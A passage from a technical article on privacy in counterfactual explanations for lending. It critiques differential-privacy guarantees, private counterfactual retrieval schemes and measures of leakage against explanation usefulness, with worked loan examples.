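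Their definition compares two data sets that differ in one record while holding the classifier fixed, but the classifier was trained on the same records. In the savings-only model, one woman's record moved the decision boundary by £500. A search that uses this classifier will reflect that move, however noisy the autoencoder is. The guarantee therefore does not cover what leaks through the classifier, even though protecting the classifier's training data was one of the paper's aims.

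The prototypes are a second problem. The paper's equation 14 computes them by averaging the codes of the raw training records without adding noise. Even if the encoder is private, computing the codes requires reading the records again, so the prototypes are not post-processing. In the small example, this is like the lender computing the private 3.3 and then averaging the real balances.

This second problem looks fixable. If every number in the code lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of 10,000 approved records changes each number in the prototype by at most 0.0001. For a code of 16 numbers, the total change is at most 0.0016, so at ε = 0.025 each number needs noise with a scale of only 0.064. The lender would have to add this ε to the autoencoder's ε.

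The noisy objective is harder to repair. In the functional mechanism, the building blocks should depend only on the weights being trained, like w² and w in the example. Yang and colleagues' building blocks also contain each record's values, so noise on the coefficients doesn't hide everything the records contribute. They also calculated the noise needed assuming one hidden layer, but the encoders in their experiments had two to five. They added layers that keep the inputs in the assumed range, but gave no new proof.

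An ε of 0.025 would limit an attacker's balanced accuracy to 0.506 if it held. But the published method has no established ε, so it is better described as a noisy generator.

### Noise on each answer

Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, tested two defences against the distance attacks, both for logistic regression. One is to train the classifier privately. The other, Laplace recourse, leaves the classifier alone and adds noise whenever someone asks for an explanation:

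1. Take the classifier's estimated probability of approval and add Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε.
2. If the result is below 0 or above 1, move it to the nearer limit.
3. Convert it to a score, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).
4. Use the score to work out how far the person is from the boundary, and move them that distance in the direction of the classifier's weights w.

Huang and colleagues argue that steps 2 to 4 are post-processing. Steps 2 and 3 are, but step 4 uses weights that the lender trained on the raw records without protection. Every released change points exactly along those weights. For the loan model, the changes in income and savings would always be in the ratio 3 to 4, whatever the noise. If removing one customer's record altered this ratio even slightly, the data sets with and without that record would produce changes in different directions. Someone could then tell the two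 data sets apart with certainty from a single letter, which no finite ε allows.

The lender could fix this by training the weights privately. But then the whole letter would be post-processing of a private classifier, and the noise in step 1 would be unnecessary.

That noise is also far too large to leave a usable explanation. Suppose the classifier gives a refused applicant a 20% chance of approval, and ε is 1. The noise lowers the probability to zero in 41% of cases, and step 3 then gives an infinite score. In another 37%, it raises the probability above one half, so the method treats her as already approved and tells her to move away from approval. In the remaining 22%, the letter at least tells her to move toward approval by a finite amount. Huang and colleagues show that the distances get closer to their true values as ε rises to 5, 10 and 20, but at those values the guarantee gives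 almost no protection or none.

In the researchers' tests, the simple distance attack did no better than guessing against Laplace recourse. Noise this large would have that effect even if the method weren't differentially private, and the attack ignored the direction of the step, through which the method leaks information. Attacks also scored far below Pawelczyk and colleagues' limit, which pleased the researchers but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

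The argument for their other method is sound, but the method makes the model less accurate. On the HELOC credit data, private training with ε = 1 reduced accuracy on new cases from 85% to 56%. A lender using such a model would refuse many people it should approve, and giving them valid explanations would do little to make up for that.

Adding noise to each answer works better when the answer combines many records. *Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) proposes StEP, which gives the person a direction to move in instead of a target. StEP adds up steps from the person towards every record the classifier approves, and gives nearby records more weight. If the weight is one divided by the distance, each record contributes a step of length 1, so adding or removing a record changes the total by at most 1.

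For our applicant at (3, 1), the approved past customers are C, D and E. Their three steps add up to 1.45 units of income and 2.30 of savings, so the advice is to raise both, but savings more. With ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, each number needs normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8, which is large enough to obscure the advice. If the lender had 3,000 approved customers spread in the same way, the total would be (1,446, 2,303), and the same noise would barely change its direction. A large lender could therefore give private advice of this kind with little loss of accuracy, though the advice would not include the £4,000 figure that she most wants.

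Like Yang and colleagues' guarantee, the one from Hamer and colleagues assumes that the classifier stays fixed while the records change. Hamer and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover grouping the records into clusters, but they used clusters to offer several directions when they compared their method with other generators. Each direction uses ε of the privacy budget, so a person who asks for three directions on five occasions uses 15ε. The published formula for the noise also contains the square of the largest step length, where the standard result has the length itself. If a lender set that length to 0.5, it would add only half the noise it needs.

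### Private training with a generator that reads records

Private training of the classifier doesn't cover NICE's letters if NICE copies their values from the raw training data.

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine and colleagues trained networks with differential privacy to detect from EEG recordings whether a person's eyes were open. They used NICE to generate counterfactuals for these networks, then ran a membership attack with and without the counterfactuals.

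| Training | Accuracy of the model | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| Private, ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| Private, ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |

The average distance between people and their counterfactuals stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 under private training. The researchers conclude that private training leaves explanations largely intact, but that releasing explanations undoes much of the protection. Their most striking result is the jump from 27% to 79% at ε = 3.

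Attack accuracy below 50% needs careful interpretation, however, because an attacker could reverse every guess. At ε = 1, this would turn the 26% accuracy without counterfactuals into 74%. If half the people tested were members, balanced accuracy would be 0.74, just above the limit of 0.73. Private training should prevent accuracy from exceeding that limit, so the test probably included unequal numbers of members and non-members.

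The paper doesn't give the proportions of members and non-members in the attack's test, but it reports that 45% of the records were used to train the model and 10% to validate it. If the attack was tested on these two groups, 82% of the people tested were members. An attacker who labelled a random 14% of them as members would then be 27% accurate, and one who labelled a random 95% as members would be 79% accurate. The whole jump in accuracy could therefore come from labelling more people as members, without any improvement in telling members from non-members.

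The paper's precision figures fit this explanation. Precision is the share of an attacker's answers of one kind that are correct. Its average over both kinds of answer, weighted by group size, would be about 70% for both of these random attackers. The researchers report 67% to 69% for the privately trained models, with or without counterfactuals. The false-positive rate would show whether the explanation is right, but they don't report it. Without it, the rise from 58% to 77% under ordinary training is also uncertain.

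The guarantee has this gap regardless of the attack's results. The paper also tests a defence that uses an ordinary model to select the most informative records, then trains privately on them. The guarantee doesn't cover the selection step either, because one person's record can affect which other records are selected.

### Comparing the placements

A lender could try to protect the generator instead. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) used differential privacy to train a neural network that turns a person's record into a counterfactual. They then copied the classifier by training a smaller network to imitate its probabilities. On one set of credit data, with 50 to 200 queries, the copies agreed with the original on 83% to 87% of cases when the attacker had ordinary counterfactuals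 and 60% to 75% with private ones. The private counterfactuals were almost useless to the attacker, since over the full range of up to 1,000 queries they gave 60% to 83% agreement, compared with 57% to 79% without any counterfactuals. On housing data they hindered the attacker, with a highest agreement of 68% compared with 75% without counterfactuals, much as in Yang and colleagues' results.

The same paper describes a method from Pentyala and colleagues' *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* that also protects the generator. The method clusters the records with a differentially private algorithm and builds recourse paths between the cluster centres, so each step leads to a typical profile instead of a real customer's record. The classifier still needs its own protection in both methods.

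Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) compared noise in the classifier, in the generator and in both in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*. They used housing data in which guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the highest agreement an attacker reached with up to 1,000 queries.

| Noise in the classifier | Noise in the generator | Highest agreement of the copy |
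|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% |
| None | 0.1 | 78% |
| None | 0.9 | 72% |
| 0.1 | None | 76% |
| 0.1 | Some | 70% |

Noise in both places protected the model best, but noise in the generator harmed users far more than it hindered the attacker. Without noise in the generator, a counterfactual raised the classifier's probability for the wanted outcome by an average of 0.49. At a noise level of 0.9, the average rise was 0.055. Someone who started at 30% would end up at about 36% after making all the suggested changes, and a lender with a threshold of 50% would refuse them again. The same noise lowered the agreement between the attacker's copy and the original model by eight points.

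The noise levels in both studies are settings of the training software, and neither paper converts them into a value of ε. The results show how noise affects copying and explanation quality, but a lender couldn't tell its customers from them what privacy guarantee they were getting.

*Where Privacy Belongs* does calculate ε. It treats the links in a network of records, such as citations between scientific papers, as private, and examines cases close to the decision boundary, where people most need recourse. Adding noise to the links before explaining, at an ε of 7.2, changed the classifier's original decision in 60% of cases on one network. In 37% of cases, the resulting counterfactual worked on the noisy network but failed on the real one.

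Adding noise to the finished explanation kept every counterfactual valid, but the privacy guarantee was misleading. The advertised ε of 7.2 applied to each number in the explanation separately. The researchers measured an ε between 573 and 753 for the whole explanation. In the worst case, an attacker could tell with certainty whether a link existed.

Their own method, private selection, draws the explanation from a list fixed in advance. It gives each candidate a usefulness score u between 0 and 1, and picks it with probability proportional to e^(εu/2). Suppose the lender's list for an applicant with an income of £30,000 contains savings of £2,000, £3,000, £4,000, £5,000 and £6,000. The first two score 0 because the lender would still refuse her with those savings. The others score 1, 0.9 and 0.8, since she would prefer to save less. At ε = 8, the letter gives a figure that is too low only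 1.7% of the time. At ε = 1, the figure is too low 30% of the time, not much better than the 40% from picking at random.

The lender can't remove invalid candidates from the list, because which candidates are invalid depends on the private data, and a gap would leak information about it. The method therefore keeps them, and the evaluation counts every invalid explanation as a failure. At ε = 8, between 35% and 61% of the explanations for cases near the boundary were valid, depending on the network and on how many links were already public. For randomly chosen cases, 14% to 22% were valid, mainly because the lists seldom contained a valid counterfactual.

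Among the proofs for noisy answers, the one for private selection is the most convincing because it covers the complete explanation. However, it still treats the trained classifier as public, and the total ε for k answers is kε. A lender that sent ten letters at ε = 8 each would have a total ε of 80.

Private training of the classifier therefore looks like the best starting point for the lender. Its guarantee covers the decisions as well as the letters, the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of applicants, and the letters can be exact and true. However, private training reduces accuracy, by amounts that vary widely. At ε = 1, the EEG model fell from 96% to 82%, while a model for locating people indoors from Wi-Fi signals fell from 100% to 40%. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that private training could move the boundary further from some people, who would then have to change more to get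 a loan. The lender has to measure both effects on its own data.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even with a privately trained classifier, the lender needs to trace every use of the raw records. Scaling each feature by its median absolute deviation is a use that is easy to miss. The lender could compute the deviation with differential privacy or take it from public income statistics. Checking letters for matches with real customers is harder to handle, because if the lender withheld every letter that matched a record, a missing letter would reveal the match. It is safer to run that check on invented applicants before release and keep the results inside the firm.

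The lender also has to decide what counts as one record. If a customer took out three loans and each is a separate row, an ε of 1 per row becomes 3 for her. Each retraining also adds to the total, so a lender that retrains every month with ε = 1 on largely the same customers reaches an ε of 12 in a year, unless it uses more careful accounting.

Differential privacy doesn't keep the model secret, because a rule can depend very little on any one borrower's data and still be valuable to a rival. A lender that trained its model with differential privacy could publish "3 · income + 4 · savings ≥ 25" on its website without weakening the guarantee. When noise hindered copying in these experiments, it did so by making the answers less accurate, and ε doesn't measure how good a copy can be.

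The guarantee doesn't cover the applicant either, because her income and savings enter the calculation after training has finished. If she is also a past borrower, it covers only her old record. A letting agent who knows the rule could still work out her income from the letter, however small ε is.

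## Protecting the data of the person who asks

Training with differential privacy protects past borrowers, but an applicant still has to disclose her income and savings to get a letter. In *Private Counterfactual Retrieval*, Nomeir, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) try to let her find out what would get her accepted without revealing anything about herself. She might want this because a formal application is expensive, the lender allows only a few attempts, or she prefers to keep her details private until her chances improve.

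In one method, the lender stores the records of people its model has accepted, and the applicant looks for the one most like her. Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025), in *What If, But Privately*, extend the method and bring its variants together. It builds on private information retrieval, which lets someone download one record from a database without revealing which one. *List-Decodable Byzantine Robust PIR* (2025) recounts that, with a single server, no perfectly private scheme needs less communication than downloading the entire database. That would protect the applicant completely, but it would also give her every customer's record. The method therefore uses several servers with identical copies of the database. It also has to help the applicant find the record most like her, because she doesn't know in advance which one it is.

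### Hiding a number from two servers

Suppose a lender looks only at how many payments a person missed last year, capped at 3, and the applicant missed 3. She can hide this number with arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers start again from 0 after 10. She picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 8, and sends it to one server. She sends 6 to the other, because 8 + 6 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Neither server alone learns anything about her missed payments, since any number of them could have produced what it received with equal probability, but the two together could recover the number by adding what they received modulo 11.

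Nomeir and colleagues split the number differently, because the servers need to compute squared distances and the squares of two parts don't add up to the square of the whole. The applicant picks a random mask Z and sends server n the number

x + αₙZ,

where x is her value and α₁ and α₂ are different public numbers, here 1 and 2. If her mask is 5, the first server gets 3 + 5 = 8, and the second gets 3 + 10 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Each number is again uninformative alone, but twice the first minus the second gives 14, or 3. With more features, she uses a separate random mask for each.

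### Finding and fetching the nearest record

For each accepted customer, with value y, server n squares the difference between y and the number it received, then adds αₙZ′. Z′ is a random number that the servers have agreed on without telling the applicant. The answer works out as

(y − x)² + αₙ[Z′ − 2(y − x)Z] + αₙ²Z².

The applicant knows the last term and subtracts it. The two servers' answers then give her two equations with two unknowns, which she solves for the squared distance. Z′ prevents her from learning anything from the expression in square brackets. The table shows the calculation for two accepted customers, modulo 11.

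| Step | One missed payment | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| First server squares the difference from 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Second server squares the difference from 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Servers add Z′ and 2Z′ (Z′ is 4 for one customer, 7 for the other) | 9 and 9 | 5 and 7 |
| Applicant subtracts Z² and 4Z², which are 3 and 1 | 6 and 8 | 2 and 6 |
| Applicant doubles the first result and subtracts the second | 4 | 9 |

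The squared distances are 4 and 9, so the customer with one missed payment is nearer. The modulus has to be a prime larger than the largest possible squared distance, R²d, where R is the highest value a feature can take and d is the number of features. Here R²d is 9, so 11 is enough.

The applicant now knows the record's position in the list. To fetch the record, she uses symmetric private information retrieval, an existing technique that also stops her from learning about the other records. In a simple version, she sends the first server a random weight for each record, say 7 and 2. She sends the second server the same weights with 1 added for the record she wants, so 8 and 2. Each server returns the weighted sum of the records plus a random number the servers share, say 5. She receives 12 and 13, and the difference, 1, is the number of missed payments in the record she wanted.

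### What the guarantee depends on

Meel and colleagues require, for every server n, that

I(x, θ*; Qₙ | D) = 0,

where x is the applicant's record, θ* is the position of the nearest accepted record, Qₙ is what she sends to server n, and D is the database. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A value of zero means that the server can't improve its guess about her, however much computing power it has.

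This guarantee holds against each server alone but fails completely if the two compare what they received. TU Berlin's *TT-Colluding PIR* points out that a shared operator or combined logs can be enough to break the assumption that the servers don't collude. If a lender ran both servers, its applicants would have to trust it not to compare the queries. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) also addresses the problem that servers can collude undetected.

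A consumer organisation could run the second server, but it would then hold a full copy of the accepted customers' records. Encryption can make a single server sufficient, but computation is much slower and the guarantee holds only while the encryption is too hard to break. *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026) combines encryption with split numbers for organisations that hold different facts about the same people. Their method finds the nearest record with a different outcome and scales to thousands of records.

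The retrieval method also assumes that the applicant knows the lender would refuse her. If she knows this because she applied, the lender already has her details. If she hasn't applied, she can't learn from the method whether she needs to change anything, because it returns the nearest accepted record even to someone the lender would approve.

### What the applicant learns about customers

The applicant sees her distance from every accepted customer, not just the nearest. In the example, the distances tell her exactly how many payments both customers missed. Nomeir and colleagues measure this leakage as

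I(y₁, …, y_M; Q, A | x),

where y₁ to y_M are the accepted records, Q is everything she sends and A is everything the servers return. They propose two ways to reduce it.

Diff-PCR returns only the differences between customers' distances, which are enough to find the smallest distance. In the example, she would see 4 − 9 = −5, which still reveals both customers' data. But if both had missed the same number of payments, she would see zero and learn only that they were equal. The modulus must be about twice as large so that she can tell negative differences from positive ones.

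Mask-PCR adds a random amount to each distance, but too little to change their order. In the paper's example, an applicant at (1, 2) has squared distances of 365 and 325 from two accepted records. The servers can add anything from 0 to 39 to each, because even 325 + 39 is below 365. To choose a safe amount, they find the smallest such gap, d_min, across all the refused applicants they know about. If any refused applicant is equally far from two accepted records, the gap is zero and the servers can't add any noise.

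The researchers calculated the leakage for a database of three random records, each with three features that take values between 0 and 3. Such a database contains about 18 bits of information.

| Scheme | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 |
| Diff-PCR | 9.0 |
| Mask-PCR, d_min = 2 | 8.7 |
| Mask-PCR, d_min = 3 | 7.4 |

The 2025 paper repeats the test with a different artificial database, but its baseline figure is higher than the total information that database could contain. The 2024 results are therefore more reliable.

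On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, the variants hardly reduced the leakage. The experiment used 100,000 possible databases of five people, so at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, could leak. All three schemes came within 0.01% of that maximum. With 20 features, the answers almost always identified which of the 100,000 databases the servers held.

These figures cover only one search and leave out the record that the applicant fetches at the end. With a few more searches, an attacker could recover the whole database. Suppose customer C's record is (4, 5), with income in units of £10,000 and savings rounded to the nearest £1,000. An attacker who searches from (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets squared distances of 41, 34 and 32. The first distance minus the second always equals twice the income minus 1. Here it is 7, so the income is 4. Likewise, the first minus the third is 9, so the savings are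 5. The attacker can work out every other accepted customer's record from the same three searches. With d features, this takes d + 1 searches.

Diff-PCR doesn't prevent this. The searches reveal how far apart the customers are on each feature, so an attacker who fetches one record can work out all the others. With Mask-PCR, the attacker can average out the noise if it changes with each search, or subtract it out if it stays the same. Because the searches are private, the lender can't see that the attacker is entering invented figures. It can only limit the number of searches, but even one honest search reveals a lot.

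### Fixed features, preferences and costs

Matching the nearest accepted record may require a change that the applicant can't make. In *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features*, Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) use three servers to let her keep some features fixed without revealing which ones.

The two-phase scheme first compares only the fixed features. The servers multiply each result by a random non-zero number, so the user sees zero for a match and a meaningless number otherwise. In the second phase, she sends a masked list of the matching records and learns her distance to only those records. The single-phase scheme gives fixed features a weight larger than R²d, so any mismatch produces a larger distance than a matching record could have. This takes less communication, but the size of the result can reveal how many fixed features differ. The table gives the leakage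 in bits for the same kind of three-record database.

| Fixed features | Single phase | Two phases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 0.0 |

The first row contains an error, because when no features are fixed, both schemes reveal the same distances and must leak the same amount. The differences when one or two features are fixed are too large to come from a similar error.

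The applicant can also give each feature a weight, higher for features she is more reluctant to change. For the applicant at (3, 1), the accepted customers C, D and E are at squared distances of 17, 68 and 29, so she would receive C's record. If she gave savings a weight of 4, the distances would be 65, 260 and 41, and she would receive E's. The servers never see the weights, whereas the lender would still learn something about her from the limits that Choudhury and colleagues suggest. But the schemes can't handle a feature that may only rise, such as age.

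The next table shows the communication needed to find the nearest record's position. The example assumes 23 features with values from 0 to 1,000, M = 10,000 accepted records, at most three fixed features, and weights from 1 to 10.

| Scheme | Servers | Numbers sent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2d + 2M | 63 kB |
| Baseline with preferences | 3 | 6d + 3M | 105 kB |
| Fixed features, single phase | 3 | 6d + 3M | 173 kB |
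| Fixed features, two phases | 3 | 9d + 9M | 282 kB |
| Fixed features and preferences, two phases | 4 | 14d + 11M | 386 kB |

These amounts are small, but the whole database is only 288 kB. The reason to use the schemes is therefore to limit what the applicant learns about customers, but they do this poorly.

The features must also be whole numbers, so the lender has to round them, and rounding can change which record is nearest. Nomeir and colleagues tested this on wines rated for quality, with 500 accepted wines in the database at a time. The method found the true nearest wine more often with finer rounding, which requires a larger modulus, and less often with more masking noise.

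### The record she receives

The applicant receives the complete record of an accepted customer, who may be a real person. Holding some features fixed can make that customer easier to recognise. In Goethals's example, Lisa might hold her gender and city fixed. Jade is the only approved woman in Brussels, so Lisa would learn that Jade is 50, married and earns $100,000.

The papers barely address this. They mention the linkage attack that Goethals and colleagues described, but treat it as a matter of the institution's privacy, whereas they focus on the applicant's. Their protections for the database limit what the applicant learns about records other than the one she retrieves. Symmetric retrieval ensures that she fetches only one record, but it doesn't protect the person whose record that is.

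The lender could instead fill the database with artificial profiles, such as the cluster centres from *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse*, which it can compute with differential privacy. But if the profiles are safe to release, the lender could publish them all and let applicants search on their own devices, which would give applicants perfect privacy without a second server or any assumption about collusion. Private retrieval would then be useful only for keeping the profiles commercially secret, and the d + 1 searches would defeat that secrecy too.

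### Asking for less information

For the loan model, the lender could publish a table of the savings an applicant needs in each income band. An applicant earning £30,000 could then find that she needs £4,000 without the lender knowing she had looked. The table would also reveal the rule to rivals, so it suits a lender that cares more about applicants' privacy than about keeping the rule secret. A lender that won't publish the table could ask only for her income band and reply with the savings figure for that band. It might already give a single figure per band to limit model copying.

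More complicated models make it harder to decide which data to leave out. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) builds its advice step by step and uses only the data each step requires. Estimates are a poor substitute for details that people withhold. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) cites earlier work that found the usual ways of estimating missing details inadequate for recourse.

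### Letters that are stolen or shared

A simpler risk is that someone else reads the applicant's letter. Even the sentence "savings of £4,000 would have been enough" reveals that the lender refused her and that she had less than that in savings. A letter that prints the whole counterfactual also discloses her income.

The lender should therefore print only the feature that needs to change and its target, and list the other features it used without their values. The applicant already knows her own income, so she loses little if the letter omits it. She still needs to check that the lender used the right figures, but she can do this by logging in to her account. Omitting the values also protects her if she has to show the letter to somebody else, such as a letting agent, although an agent who knows the rule could still work back to them from an exact target.

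The lender's own copies of the letters need the same care, because they can end up in email archives, error logs and contractors' systems, where nobody thinks of them as financial records. The lender could keep them in one place, encrypt them, record who opens them and allow access only to staff who handle complaints. Developers can usually test the generator on invented applicants.

To give repeat applicants the same answer, which limits model copying, the lender must store past answers. It can file each one without a name, under a code computed from the applicant's figures. An ordinary hash, which scrambles the figures in a fixed way, would be too weak because a thief could hash every plausible combination of income and savings and look for matches. The code should therefore also depend on a secret key that the lender stores elsewhere.

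How long to keep a letter depends on what the applicant may need it for. The GDPR allows firms to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, while Regulation B requires American lenders to keep a refused consumer's application and any written reasons for 25 months. If the lender promises to honour the figure in the letter for a year, someone has to keep proof of that promise for the year. The lender could sign the letter digitally and let the applicant store it, so the lender wouldn't need its own copy as proof, but the signature would also let anyone who stole the letter prove that it is genuine.

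## Comparing designs on both sides: a worked release decision

Once the lender has measured how useful its letters are and how much they reveal, it still has to decide which letter to send. It can do this in four steps:

1. Fix the threat statement, the measures of usefulness and leakage, and any minimum standard, before seeing results.
2. Compute every measure for every design, using the same applicants and the same attackers.
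3. Discard any design that another one beats on at least one measure and at least matches on the rest.
4. Choose among the designs that are left, and write down why.

Each design left after step 3 is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other design is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *DeepLeak* uses this idea to compare defences for explanations of image classifiers. Its plots show the share of training members an attack finds at a 0.1% false-alarm rate on one axis and the explanation's usefulness on the other. But it measures usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that was identical for everybody would get a perfect score.

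*P²CE* (Mendes de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) offers users several Pareto-optimal counterfactuals that balance different kinds of feasibility, and lets them make the last choice. This wouldn't work for privacy, because a letter that offered both an exact and a vaguer figure would reveal the exact one.

### What a single score hides

Replacing steps 3 and 4 with one overall score can hide differences between designs. Vo and colleagues used a score that combines the diversity of a set of counterfactuals with their sparsity. On data about students' grades, their method L2C scored 38.51 and DiCE's genetic search scored 38.54, but all of L2C's counterfactuals were valid, compared with 85% of DiCE's.

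A combined score can hide leakage in the same way. In *Where Privacy Belongs*, the method with the misleading guarantee would rank first on any average of validity, false explanations and advertised ε. The paper lists these measures separately and adds a column for whether the guarantee covers the whole explanation, which is the only column that reveals the problem.

### The Greenwich study

In *Balancing Explainability Strength and Privacy in Counterfactual Explanations for Insider Threat Detection*, Azam, Loukas and Panaousis (2026) of the University of Greenwich tried to make counterfactuals as useful as possible under a limit on leakage. They trained classifiers on simulated office records to flag employees who might be misusing their access. A counterfactual tells an analyst what would have had to be different for the classifier to label an employee harmless.

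Their measure of usefulness is

strength = 1 − |b̂ − b| / |b|,

where b is the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary and b̂ is the change that the counterfactual makes. A negative result counts as zero. Their measure of leakage is

leakage = F(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

Here Δ is the change from the employee's record to the counterfactual, and Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together, across all employees. The expression in brackets is the squared size of the change, adjusted for that variation. F is the chi-squared distribution function, which turns this squared size into a number between 0 and 1.

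The researchers generated counterfactuals for 30 employees with DiCE. Most had a strength of at least 0.85, but over half had a leakage above 0.10 and nearly half were above 0.20. They then added random noise to keep leakage under a cap of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. More than 60% of employees kept a strength of at least 0.70 with the cap at 0.05, and at least 0.85 with the cap at 0.10. The paper doesn't report a share for the 0.20 cap. Under the strictest cap, the noise method averaged a strength of 0.90 and a leakage of 0.05, compared with 0.94 and 0.25 for Wachter and colleagues' method and 0.93 and 0.24 for L2C.

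Neither score measures what a lender or an applicant would care about, even though the results look like a large gain in privacy for a small loss of usefulness. Strength is the same whether a change is too small or too large by the same amount. If our loan applicant needs another £3,000 in savings, advice to save £2,700 more and advice to save £3,300 more both have a strength of 0.90, but only the second would get her the loan. The study doesn't report how many counterfactuals still changed the classifier's answer after the noise.

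The leakage score depends only on the size of the change, and the researchers ran no attack to check that it reflects what an attacker could learn. With Σ computed from the lender's five past customers, leakage is 0.24 for the nearest point to our applicant, 0.37 for the exact savings figure of £4,000, and 0.56 for £5,000. The nearest point also has a perfect strength of 1, so it scores best even though a letter containing it can reveal the lender's whole rule. A generator that returned a real customer's record would also get a low leakage score, as long as that customer resembled the applicant.

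The paper's calculations also have problems. In its worked example, the squared size of the change is 5.064 across two features. The published formula gives a leakage of 0.92, but the paper reports 0.0438. The paper also uses 5.991 as the cutoff for a leakage cap of 0.05, but by its own definition that is the cutoff for 0.95, and the correct cutoff is 0.10. It reports an average leakage of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is impossible if every employee was at or below the cap. Zero-mean noise increases the squared size of a change on average, so it is unclear how it could have reduced the leakage score.

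The study describes its noise as differentially private. Sensitivity is the most that one person's record could change the result, but the study sets it to the length of each employee's own change, which doesn't limit what another record could do. Even if it did, the noise in the worked example would correspond to an ε of about 120 at a δ of 1/100,000. Capping leakage and then maximising usefulness is still a good idea, but it needs a leakage measure based on an attack and a usefulness measure that penalises false advice.

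### Four letters for one applicant

Our applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £1,000, and the lender approves when 3 · income + 4 · savings ≥ 25. The lender is considering four letters:

- **Exact nearest point.** An income of £44,400 and savings of £2,920 would have been enough.
- **Exact savings figure.** Savings of £4,000 would have been enough.
- **Rounded savings figure.** The lender rounds the figure up to a multiple of £5,000, which gives £5,000.
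- **Noisy savings figure.** The lender adds Laplace noise with a scale of £1,000 to the exact figure, with or without a safety margin.

The lender measures usefulness by the total change recommended in the letter and the share of letters that are false, which it limits to 5%. To measure leakage, it assumes the attacker knows that the rule is linear and how the lender writes its letters. It then measures how far off the attacker's estimate of the savings threshold is after one letter, and how many applications the attacker needs to recover the rule to the nearest pound.

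| Letter | Average total change | False letters | Attacker's average error | Applications to recover the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest point | 3.36 | 0% | £0 | 1 |
| Exact savings figure | 3 | 0% | £0 | 2 |
| Rounded up to £5,000 | 4 | 0% | £1,000 | 26 |
| Noise, no margin | 3 | 50% | £1,000 | At most 28 |
| Noise, margin of £2,300 | 5.3 | 5% | £1,000 | At most 28 |

The letter with the exact savings figure is better than the one with the exact nearest point because it requires a smaller change from the applicant and an attacker needs one more letter to exploit it. This holds only if the lender chose summed distance beforehand. By straight-line distance, the nearest point requires a change of only 2.4 units, and neither letter would be better on both counts.

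The rounded figure is always enough in this model because extra savings never count against anyone. Rounding up isn't safe in every model. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours two to four years in a job, where rounding three years up to five would give false advice.

After reading the rounded letter, an attacker knows that £1,000 is too little and £5,000 is enough. If every figure in between is equally likely, the best guess is £3,000, which is off by £1,000 on average. By varying the income over about 15 letters, the attacker could find that the advice drops from £10,000 to £5,000 at an income of £16,667, so £5,000 must be the exact threshold there. It is quicker to get one letter and then submit 12 applications with savings between £1,000 and £5,000, halving the range each time. Repeating this at a second income recovers the rule in 26 applications altogether.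 Using only the decisions would take 28, so the rounded letters add almost nothing to what the attacker could learn without them.

Rounding is less useful against attacks that don't need exact figures. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) reports that rounding a model's confidence scores or the strengths in its explanations had no effect on the paper's attack.

### What noise costs

Laplace noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of the noisy letters name a figure that is too low. In 2.5% of them, the figure would even be below the £1,000 that the applicant already has. Adding a margin m reduces the share of false letters to

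½ · e^(−m/scale).

To bring the share of false letters down to 5%, m must be 2.3 times the scale, or £2,300 here. The applicant would then have to save another £5,300 on average instead of £3,000. For 1% false letters, the margin is £3,900 and the average is £6,900. A margin makes false letters rarer but no less harmful, because the figures in those that remain are still £1,000 too low on average.

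*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar calculation for noise in how people carry out a recommendation. In its example, someone told to raise their salary by $500 may get a raise of $505 or $499.95. If the noise is symmetric, a recommendation exactly on the boundary of a linear model fails half the time. The method lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate and finds a low-effort recommendation that meets it. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of £1,000 in savings, a 5% failure rate requires a margin of about £1,640. A lender that added its own noise would need a larger margin to cover both that noise and applicants' small misses.

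Rounding usually costs applicants less than noise for the same average error in the attacker's estimate. If thresholds are spread evenly, rounding up costs applicants £2 on average for every £1 of average error it causes the attacker. Noise costs £2.30 when 5% of letters are false, and matches rounding only if the lender accepts 6.8% false letters. The noisy letter with a margin survives step 3 only because it may force the attacker to submit up to two more applications, which hardly justifies sending one applicant in 20 a false figure. The lender would also have to reuse each applicant's noisy figure, because averaging 200 letters with fresh noise would reveal her threshold to within about £100.

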